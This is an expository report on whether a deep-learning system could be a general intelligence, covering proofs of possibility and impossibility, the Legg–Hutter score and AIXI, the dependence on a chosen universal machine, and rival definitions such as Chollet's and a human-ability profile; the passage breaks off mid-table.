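# Could a deep-learning system be a general intelligence? The attempts to settle the question by definition and proof

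## What the question means and what a proof would need

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs in which a large mathematical model, called an artificial neural network, gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such programs now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether one could ever be generally intelligent, roughly in the sense that people are, and most of that disagreement is about evidence of what present systems can do. A smaller group has tried to settle the question by proof. Some hold that mathematics guarantees that a neural network could be generally intelligent, and others that mathematics rules it out. Both sides cite real theorems, and the problems usually come from the terms used to apply those theorems to the question. "General intelligence" has no agreed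 definition and, less obviously, neither do "deep learning" and "could".

### Networks, training and computation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, goes in as a list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the results, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the output. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

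Training is the search for good weights. In an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016), one of the founders of the field, described the weights as knobs on a machine. An engineer runs a training example through the machine, measures the error, works out which way to turn each knob to make the error smaller, turns them all a little and goes on to the next example. In symbols, each weight wᵢ changes by the rule

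wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · ∂E/∂wᵢ

where E is the error, ∂E/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and η is a small step size. This is gradient descent. LeCun compared it to walking in mountain fog and following the steepest way down to reach the village in the valley. The comparison also suggests what can go wrong, since a walker who feels only the slope underfoot may end up in some other hollow.

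Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then performs an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content of the tokens. The feed-forward step transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the network outputs one new token. This run from input to output is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass has the same number of successive stages for a hard question as for an easy one.

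To produce longer text, the surrounding program appends each new token to the input and runs the network again. If the network outputs the token F(w) for the text w, its next input is w followed by F(w). When the extra tokens are intermediate working, researchers call them a chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without one.

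The usual standard for power in this sense is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and an endless tape, on which it reads and writes one square at a time. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable, but some well-defined functions are not. The best-known example is the function that tells, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a program can, given unlimited time and memory.

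### Three meanings of "could in principle"

A claim that a network could in principle do something may mean that the behaviour is representable, meaning that some setting of the weights produces it, even if training would not find that setting. It may mean that the behaviour is learnable, meaning that a training procedure finds such weights with feasible data and computing time. Or it may mean that people can build a system that does it, by any method, with the money, machines and knowledge they have. Every learnable behaviour is representable, but training may miss some representable ones, which people can sometimes construct by hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly treats which functions a network can represent efficiently, whether training reaches a useful solution, and how well that solution performs beyond the training sample as separate problems with separate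 theories.

Adding two whole numbers illustrates two meanings of "could": that a network can represent a solution, and that training can find it. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers correctly on at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random test pairs. Entrants may work out the weights analytically, which the rules describe as a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, or obtain them from a generic training algorithm. The smallest analytic entry on the board has 10 weights, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent has since designed one with 5. The smallest trained entry has 62, and *MicroAdder* (2026), by Zarechnev and Anthropic's AI model Claude, reports a trained network with 57. Zarechnev and Claude call the difference between analytic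 and trained sizes the discoverability gap, and it depends on the training recipe as well as on the network. Their training runs at first succeeded from about one random starting point in ten and later from all of them, mainly because they fed the network far more sums with long chains of carries and phased these out on a fixed schedule.

Ten-digit addition is therefore learnable as well as representable, though learning it takes more weights. With longer numbers, a model may fail to learn addition from examples even though it can represent it. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, trained a small add-on to an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. The resulting model was right on 91.5 per cent of sums of 1 to 12 digits, 13.0 per cent at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30. An AI coding agent then calculated extra weights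 and wrote them into the same original model, without using gradient descent or fitting anything to the answers of example sums. In all ten sessions, half of them on a smaller model from the same family, the altered network made no mistakes on test sums of 1 to 30 digits, even though the agent had never been allowed to try it on numbers longer than 12 digits.

This failure involved one training method, one set of examples and four configurations, so it does not show that training could never find the weights. The written weights are not a perfect adder either. They can give a wrong answer when five to eight neighbouring columns each have digits that sum to 9, because a carry may then have to pass through more columns than the added circuit can handle. Random test numbers rarely contain such a run, so whether these models "can add" depends on whether the target is a score on random sums or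 correctness on every sum.

The answer also depends on the kind of system. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes trained controllers that carry out arithmetic one elementary step at a time. They learned binary addition from numbers of at most 3 digits. Many of them, though not under every training schedule, then added 5,000-digit numbers, which takes about 50 million steps.

Representability alone may be almost trivial to establish for general intelligence. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible course of a conversation, up to a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits, with the next reply beside each. The table is finite, so a program could consist of nothing else, and a large enough network could store it too. Universal approximation, the property that large networks can match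 any continuous function on a bounded region, is more than enough to guarantee this. But the table would not fit inside the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks no program could pass a conversational test of intelligence has to make a claim about resources. He also reports a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. A machine of modest size could then represent the behaviour, but no human could ever write the program.

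### The form of a proof

A proof of possibility needs one example. Write C for a class of systems and G for the behaviour that counts as success. The proof must establish:

there is a system s in C such that s achieves G.

A proof of impossibility must establish:

for every system s in C, s fails to achieve G.

An impossibility proof has to cover systems that nobody has designed yet, so testing cannot prove impossibility when C is unbounded. The usual method is to find a property that all members of C share and G excludes.

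Addition again gives a small example. Here C contains every deterministic machine, of any size and with any training, that reads two numbers column by column from the left and must output each digit of the sum as soon as it has read that column. No machine in C can add every pair of numbers correctly. In both 499 + 500 and 499 + 501, the first column holds a 4 and a 5, but the correct hundreds digit is 9 in the first sum (999) and 0 in the second (1000). The machine has had the same input both times, so it outputs the same digit and is wrong at least once. More weights or more data cannot help. The theorem does not apply to a machine that starts from the right or reads both numbers in full before it answers.

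A proof of either kind about intelligence needs four parts: a definition of the target, a defined class of systems, a theorem about that class, and a link from the theorem to real tasks. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) supplies all four for arithmetic. The target is an exact answer for numbers of any length. The class consists of networks that work on an external sheet of cells. In each forward pass, the network receives three cells and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program then writes the outputs down and moves the view, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. The theorem, which Mohsenvand checked in the proof language Lean, is that such a network is exact on all inputs if and only if it is exact on the 2,446 views that the program can present. A small trained model gave the correct output for every one.

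The link took separate work because real chips round numbers, and rounding can change an output. On the laptop that ran the model, the correct output scored at least 3.02 higher than the next-highest output on the network's internal scale. A further theorem guarantees that disturbances smaller than half that margin don't change any answer. The Lean proof doesn't cover the layout program or the pencil-and-paper procedures themselves. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of the 220 long sums and products that Mohsenvand set, which is good evidence of skill at arithmetic but doesn't guarantee that it will solve the next problem correctly.

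A proof that some system in a class achieves G also applies to every wider class that includes it, while a proof that every system in a class fails also applies to every narrower class within it. Reversing either inference is invalid, even if the theorem is correct. For example, a proof that a single forward pass cannot solve a problem does not show that a model with a chain of thought cannot solve it. The choice of target also matters, since a proof that no system can solve every possible problem leaves open whether one could solve the problems that people solve.

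In practice, the weak parts of a proof are often those around the theorem, such as its definitions and assumptions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed such theorems and found some too specific, or too dependent on implicit assumptions, to apply widely. It lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved but not rigorously, with the note "definition of superhuman?" For possibility results, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with how actual transformers behaved. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy, since the latter tend to rest on hand-made constructions that training is not guaranteed to find. For example, several of the theories classify parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd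 number of 1s, as easy, but the small transformers trained in the study could not fit even the training examples.

### Which systems count as deep learning

The same weights can belong to several classes, depending on what surrounds them. Altabaa and colleagues confine their seven theories to one forward pass, and note that a transformer that generates intermediate tokens can simulate any computation given enough steps. The class also affects what a test can establish. Mohsenvand's guarantee holds because each step depends on only three cells. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough if steps also depend on earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. For any such set, some network passes every test and still errs on a longer run.

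Loops can also be part of the network itself. A recurrent network passes its internal state from one step to the next. Liu estimates in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that such a network could probably add with fewer than 10 parameters, but grants that using one in a contest for transformers may feel like "cheating".

Tools extend the system further beyond the network. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits and found that accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could execute code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. Mohsenvand objects that tool use "places the computation outside the network". A proof checker raises the same issue for mathematics, and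 people dispute how much credit the network then deserves. AdderBoard, which has a narrower purpose, counts an entry as legitimate if the surrounding code would work for a different task with different weights.

Published definitions of deep learning do not settle which systems count. *Deep Learning*, a 2015 conference tutorial by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, defined it as machine learning based on learning multiple levels of representation, a definition that does not mention gradient descent. *For the Record*, a short anonymous post on the forum LessWrong in 2023, gives a stricter rule of thumb. The rest of its title, "DL ∩ ASI = ∅", means that no system is both deep learning and an artificial superintelligence. The post counts an architecture as deep learning if it has at least millions of parameters that start out random, sit in largely uniform layers and change by a simple algorithm such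 as backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. Under this rule the 57-weight adder is not deep learning, although it is a transformer trained from a random start.

The post contains a weak thesis, that deep learning, including future architectures, will not suffice for superintelligence, and a strong one, that the first superintelligence will have no deep-learning component at all. Even a few network layers for processing images would refute the strong thesis, though using deep learning to help design the system's chips would not. The author set the target at feats like enclosing a star to capture its energy, to avoid disputes over "human-level", and recorded the prediction without arguing for it. One commenter answered that the probability of the weak thesis depended on "how much non-DL is allowed" and on whether the system had to be one monolithic network. Until those conditions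 are specified, a defender of the weak thesis could say that any successful system with a hand-written search routine doesn't count as deep learning.

Another reply went to the opposite extreme, claiming that there are "absolutely no intelligent systems which are not a special case of deep ...", because intelligence rests on adjusting large networks of interactions, by backpropagation or otherwise. On this definition, human brains are deep-learning systems, so a generally intelligent deep-learning system already exists. The commenter denied that the point was vacuous, and it does include the substantive conjecture that anything which does Bayesian inference (updating beliefs by the rules of probability) will contain something resembling gradient descent in a network. But once this hypothesis about intelligence becomes part of the definition, no discovery about trained networks could count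 against the conclusion.

A useful definition of a deep-learning system has to leave open whether such a system could be a general intelligence. In this report, a deep-learning system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from a many-layered neural network trained by gradient descent. "Mainly" leaves borderline cases, so any theorem about such systems also has to specify whether they may loop, store notes or use tools.

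## Defining intelligence as a score over all possible environments

A proof also needs a definition of intelligence, and the most general one available is a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions of human intelligence proposed by psychologists and other experts, and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. The resulting formula makes no reference to people or language and applies to anything that takes in signals and sends signals back. In principle, one could therefore use it in a theorem comparing a person, a chess program and a neural network on one scale.

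### The formula, term by term

In the formal setting, an agent (π) and an environment (μ) take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, another guess may win more often, and a good agent would switch to it after enough rounds. Rewards convey the goal because a tester, like someone training a dog, cannot assume that the agent understands instructions.

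V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Over an endless future this total could be infinite, so Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The standard remedy is to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but rewards beyond some horizon then hardly count, and for any horizon there are tasks that need a longer one. Within the limit of 1, Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. Games of chance qualify because a program can calculate that a fair coin lands heads with probability one half, even though it cannot predict the toss.

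There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Test-writers count 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. Legg and Hutter's definition gives simple environments more weight in order to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

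The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K(μ)). Multiplying the weights by the expected rewards and adding everything up gives

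Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. Υ(π) is the Legg–Hutter score of agent π.

Legg and Hutter check that the score ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so this adds little to its total, and it can do nothing else. Deep Blue therefore ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. This learner plays chess badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

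The score does not depend on how an agent produces its actions. A giant table of ready-made replies, like the one in Aaronson's argument about conversation, would count as intelligent if it performed well, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They also argue that the no-free-lunch theorem, which some critics cite, does not apply to the score because the theorem weights all problems equally and the score does not.

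### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier and from which the score derives. AIXI first assigns each environment a probability according to its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of environments that predicted the observation well and lower the others. It then considers all possible futures, weights them by the current probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The predictive half of this procedure is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts how a sequence will continue by using every program that reproduces the sequence so far and giving shorter programs more weight.

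No program can carry out this procedure, because no program can calculate K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for some output requires ruling out every shorter program, including any still running, and no program can determine in general whether another will ever stop. A search can lower its estimate of K towards the true value by finding shorter programs, but it can never establish in general that it has reached that value. The score depends on K, so it has the same problem, and it also requires an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter note that even if the values of K were known, AIXI's calculation of future rewards would be infeasible in practice.

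Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had sketched how such a test might work. A tester would generate random programs, treat each as an environment, run the agent in a large but finite sample of them, and combine the results into an estimate of the agent's score. The test would replace K with a computable substitute that also counts a program's running time.

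This matters less for a proof than for a test, because people can prove theorems about quantities they cannot calculate. Legg and Hutter compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is precise even though no finite set of checks can certify that a sequence meets it. The more serious difficulty is that K has no value until someone chooses a programming language.

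### How the ranking depends on the machine

In the theory, a universal Turing machine, meaning a Turing machine that can run any program, serves as the programming language. There are infinitely many of these machines, but the invariance theorem limits how much the choice between them affects complexity. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the interpreter. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object whose shortest description takes a billion.

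Changing the complexity of environments by a few bits can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose that agent A earns a reward of 1 in an environment of complexity 2 and nothing in an environment of complexity 5, that agent B does the reverse, and that both earn nothing anywhere else. Then A scores 2⁻² = 1/4 and B scores 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. On a different universal machine, the first environment could have complexity 5 and the second complexity 2. A would then score 1/32 and B would score 1/4, so the ranking would reverse even though both agents behave as before and each complexity has changed by only 3 bits.

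Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that "the relative intelligence of agents can change" with the choice of machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. Leike and Hutter proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Their version of the score discounts later rewards and covers a slightly wider class of environments, and they describe their results as "entirely negative".

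In pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. If some program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of wrong predictions about it, at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine changes that complexity, and therefore the limit, by at most a constant, though the constant may be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a related guarantee for a predictor that uses one machine on problems weighted by another. The constants in this guarantee grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter. By the paper's bound, a discrepancy of 10 bits could change an environment's relative weight by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. But the guarantee keeps the same form, and the constants don't depend on how long the prediction goes on.

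Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. A predictor sees the true next symbol whatever it predicted, so it eventually recovers from bad initial probabilities. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its initial probabilities make a harmless action look disastrous, it will avoid that action and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

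Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, exploits this. It starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. It then defines an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new mixture meets the same formal requirements as the old one, and a suitable universal machine produces it.

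Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, ν and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the odds between them, and the agent keeps assigning a probability of about 99 per cent to ν. If it deviates, ν gives no reward and the ordinary mixture gives at most 1, so the expected reward for deviating is at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly less than 0.01. Following the policy is therefore the only optimal action whenever its expected reward is more than 0.01. For example, a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly earns 1/3 on average. AIXI with the matching prior will follow that policy and do worse than random guessing, which earns 1/2.

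As a result, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a universal machine on which the policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This is because AIXI built on that machine gets the maximum score there, and it imitates the policy for as long as the rewards appreciably affect the score. AIXI can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum if we build it on a suitably dogmatic machine but score it on an ordinary one.

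One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the score's weights so that it does badly. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment that gives no reward, ever, if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. AIXI then scores almost 0, and an agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1.

The weaker property of Pareto optimality does not help defend AIXI. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property on every machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other agent has it too, because whenever two policies differ in a way that affects their rewards, some computable environment rewards the first and not the second. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

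These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not how much real agents' scores would differ between two ordinary programming languages. Some of the bad machines, though, are not far from ordinary ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.01. To run the bad machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a description of the policy, of ε and of the machine itself, plus a constant number of bits. That description is short for a policy as simple as doing nothing.

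Extra exploration would help. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best available in every environment, regardless of the choice of machine. To do this, it must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every policy does badly, because no policy could then do better.

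### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that the bad machines are contrived and a definition should use a natural one. Müller tried to make this idea precise in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose s is a string of a million random bits. On an ordinary machine, the probability that a random program prints s is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s whenever its input is a single 0, and treat any input that starts with 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but on it the probability of s is more than one half. Most people would call the second machine unnatural, but nothing in the theory justifies that judgment.

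Müller noticed that the bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs all of s to imitate the bad one. This suggested that unnatural machines might be hard to imitate in general. Müller therefore set up a random walk over all universal machines, in which each step leads from a machine to one that it imitates after reading one more random bit. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

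The walk from machine to machine doesn't always settle, because it can enter an endless chain and has a positive chance of never coming back. Müller constructs such a chain, in which each machine imitates the next with a probability that rises rapidly towards 1, and compares it to a computer virus. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but no such set is the uniquely right one, because relabelling the outputs, so that each string stands for a different object, turns any suitable set into another that is equally suitable. Müller argues that this ambiguity will defeat every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine.

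More recently, researchers have looked for properties that a good machine should have. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, allow negative rewards, or punishments, and consider two conditions. The first is that an agent should score 0 if it behaves the same when rewards and punishments are swapped. The second is that if an agent scores x, its opposite, which seeks punishments exactly as the original seeks rewards, should score −x.

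They prove that the two conditions are equivalent, although the second looks stronger. The proof uses an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then acts throughout either as a given agent or as its opposite. This agent behaves the same when rewards and punishments are swapped, so by the first condition it scores 0. Its score is also the average of the given agent's score and its opposite's, so if one scores x, the other must score −x.

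Alexander and colleagues propose this symmetry as a candidate desirable property, and say that such properties remain elusive. It would exclude some lopsided machines but leave more than one. Each environment has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are exchanged. If the weights are symmetric, raising the weights of an environment and its mirror image by the same amount keeps them symmetric but may change the agents' ranking.

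Averaging over machines does not avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that spread their initial probability over many universal machines, and proves that they form the same class as the ordinary ones, so choosing weights for the machines replaces choosing a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people can converge on because it stands out. Each researcher could still write programs in any language by including an interpreter. Such a convention would give everyone the same scores, but it would not give a sceptic a reason to think that a higher-scoring agent is more intelligent.

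### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that Leike and Hutter's theorems are a symptom of a deeper mistake. Let f₁ be software, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the environment, including the people who judge the result. Performance is then f₃(f₂(f₁)). The same f₁ may behave quite differently with a different f₂, so any claim about how intelligent f₁ is by itself depends on an unstated interpreter. Bennett calls this way of thinking "computational dualism", after Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) extends the criticism to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill at acquiring new skills, which also relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

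The objection applies better to AIXI than to the score. The machine on which AIXI is built determines its initial probabilities and through them its behaviour, much as an interpreter determines what a program does. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, π stands for behaviour, whatever software and hardware produce it, so the same program run with a different interpreter would count as a different agent. The machine affects the score through the weights on environments, and anyone proposing an alternative definition has to say what should replace those weights.

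Bennett proposes to describe mind, body and environment as one system and to replace simplicity with "weakness". Of all the policies that fit the examples so far, a learner should prefer the one compatible with the most possible outputs. In experiments on binary arithmetic, Bennett reports, this preference generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than a preference for simplicity. Bennett also argues that no other preference learns from fewer examples if all tasks expressible in a given finite vocabulary are equally likely. The vocabulary represents what a particular body or computer can register and do. Bennett's upper limit on intelligence holds for a fixed vocabulary, so it also depends on which vocabulary is chosen, although an engineer can at least inspect the hardware that the vocabulary describes.

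The 2025 survey counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. This ordering needs no weights, but it cannot rank two systems if each can complete a task that the other cannot.

### The score as a continuum

Both inventors of the score returned to it as co-authors of a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* treats intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the upper end, which real systems can only approach from below. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues argue that a continuum makes it unnecessary to fix the exact scores at which a system becomes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or an artificial superintelligence (ASI), as long as the two differ significantly. They say their use of the score "is not literal" and serves to give the discussion a formal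 grounding.

They also answer several objections. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and provably improve with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal step in intelligence. If all computable tasks seem too broad a range, one could restrict the score to tasks of present and future human interest, but this would lose many of AIXI's guarantees. Since AIXI is a learner, a fair comparison would be with a network together with its training algorithm. A trained network would be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

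They note that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but concede that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. In effect, the data would then determine which environments count most.

This is a reasonable way to use the score when discussing where the technology may go, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular system is generally intelligent. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Both definitions compare systems with people, and neither requires a score. Placing agents on a continuum also requires ordering them, and their order under the Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of universal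 Turing machine.

### What a proof about networks could use

The score does yield one possibility theorem of the kind the debate needs. Leike and Hutter prove that, on any fixed machine, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, which is the maximum. The agent only has to store a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first k steps, because discounting makes rewards after a late enough step negligible. As with Aaronson's table of conversations, a large enough network could store this table. For any fixed machine, then, a network could score close to the maximum by looking up each action in a single forward pass, without loops, notes or tools.

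The theorem does not establish whether such a network can be learned. The table grows exponentially with k, and no program can compute its entries for every k, because AIXI is not computable. The theorem also gives a different network for each machine, and no single network works for all of them. The environment used to rig the score against AIXI depends only on the agent's first action, so the same method works against any network whose first action is fixed.

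An impossibility proof would also face the problem of choosing a universal machine. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that if someone proved an upper limit on the score of feasible machines, and humans scored above it, something in human thought would have to be incomputable. They knew of no such limit. Leike and Hutter's result excludes one for computable agents in general, though a limit that depends on a network's size or training time remains conceivable. Anyone who proved such a limit for one universal machine would have to justify choosing that machine or prove the limit for all of them.

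Some results in this area hold for every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a study of agents that reason about one another, acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary set of initial beliefs with an arbitrary machine. It proves its main theorem about the resulting beliefs for every choice of machine, but that theorem concerns how similar an agent and its environment can be and does not rank agents.

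Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the formula would not include a pass mark for general intelligence. A theorem could establish that one network outscores another, or that it comes within some distance of the maximum, but it could not show that a network is generally intelligent without a separately chosen pass mark. Nobody can calculate the human score, which might seem the natural choice. Legg and Hutter also suspected that it might not be especially high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

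## Defining general intelligence by human ability or by speed of learning

The Legg–Hutter score covers every computable environment but has no pass mark for general intelligence. Most rival definitions cover only tasks that matter to people, which makes a pass mark easier to choose. Some of these definitions measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks, and others measure how well it performs compared with people. Psychologists have an older concept of general intelligence, based on how scores on different tests correlate.

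### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence. People use planning, memory and study to play chess well, so many researchers expected that a program would need the same general abilities to beat a champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its methods carried over only to similar board games. Developers who know a task in advance can give a program skill at it by writing in their own knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Even a lookup table could master a video game if it stored a good action for each of enough situations and, in any new situation, used the action stored for the most similar one.

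Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and what it saw in training. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, H(S) its Kolmogorov complexity, and H(S | X) the length of the shortest program that produces S from X. The definition has three main terms:

- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S), the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
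- Experience: E, the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives in training, divided by H(S). A slow learner that needs the same information repeatedly pays for it each time.
- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(S | fit, start) / H(S), where "fit" is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. This is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both that program and the initial system.

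Chollet illustrates the third term with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if x is greater than 0". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

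I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where θ is the required skill, ω is the value placed on reaching it, and the sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that skill, weighted by its probability p(C). Suppose that two systems start with P = 0.2 and master a task with GD = 0.6. If the first needs experience of 0.3, its ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If the second needs 1.0, its ratio is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

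The formula applies only to the learner. For Chollet, a neural network together with its training algorithm is an intelligent system, while the trained network is a "skill program", an output with no intelligence of its own. Current language models make this distinction harder to draw, because a model with fixed weights can learn a new task from examples in its input. If the tester treats the model as the learner, everything the model learned in training counts as priors, which increases P and lowers the score. Any proof about a network's intelligence in this sense must therefore specify when learning begins.

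Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, since it contains Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet built a practical test on the same principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which developers cannot see. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw a missing grid. Solving them requires only knowledge that Chollet considers innate in people, such as knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

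Chollet judged in 2019 that deep-learning models generalised only locally, much like the lookup table, but allowed that methods derived from deep learning might do better. His definition excludes no kind of machine, and he does not present it as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A scholar who learned slowly but eventually mastered twenty fields would score badly on Chollet's measure, although most people would call that scholar intelligent.

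### Matching a human profile

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. They pick ten broad abilities, adapt human tests for each, and weight each at 10 per cent, with a total of 100 per cent meaning AGI. They leave out physical skills and economic value, and the standard is one well-educated adult, not the combined expertise of all such adults.

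| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
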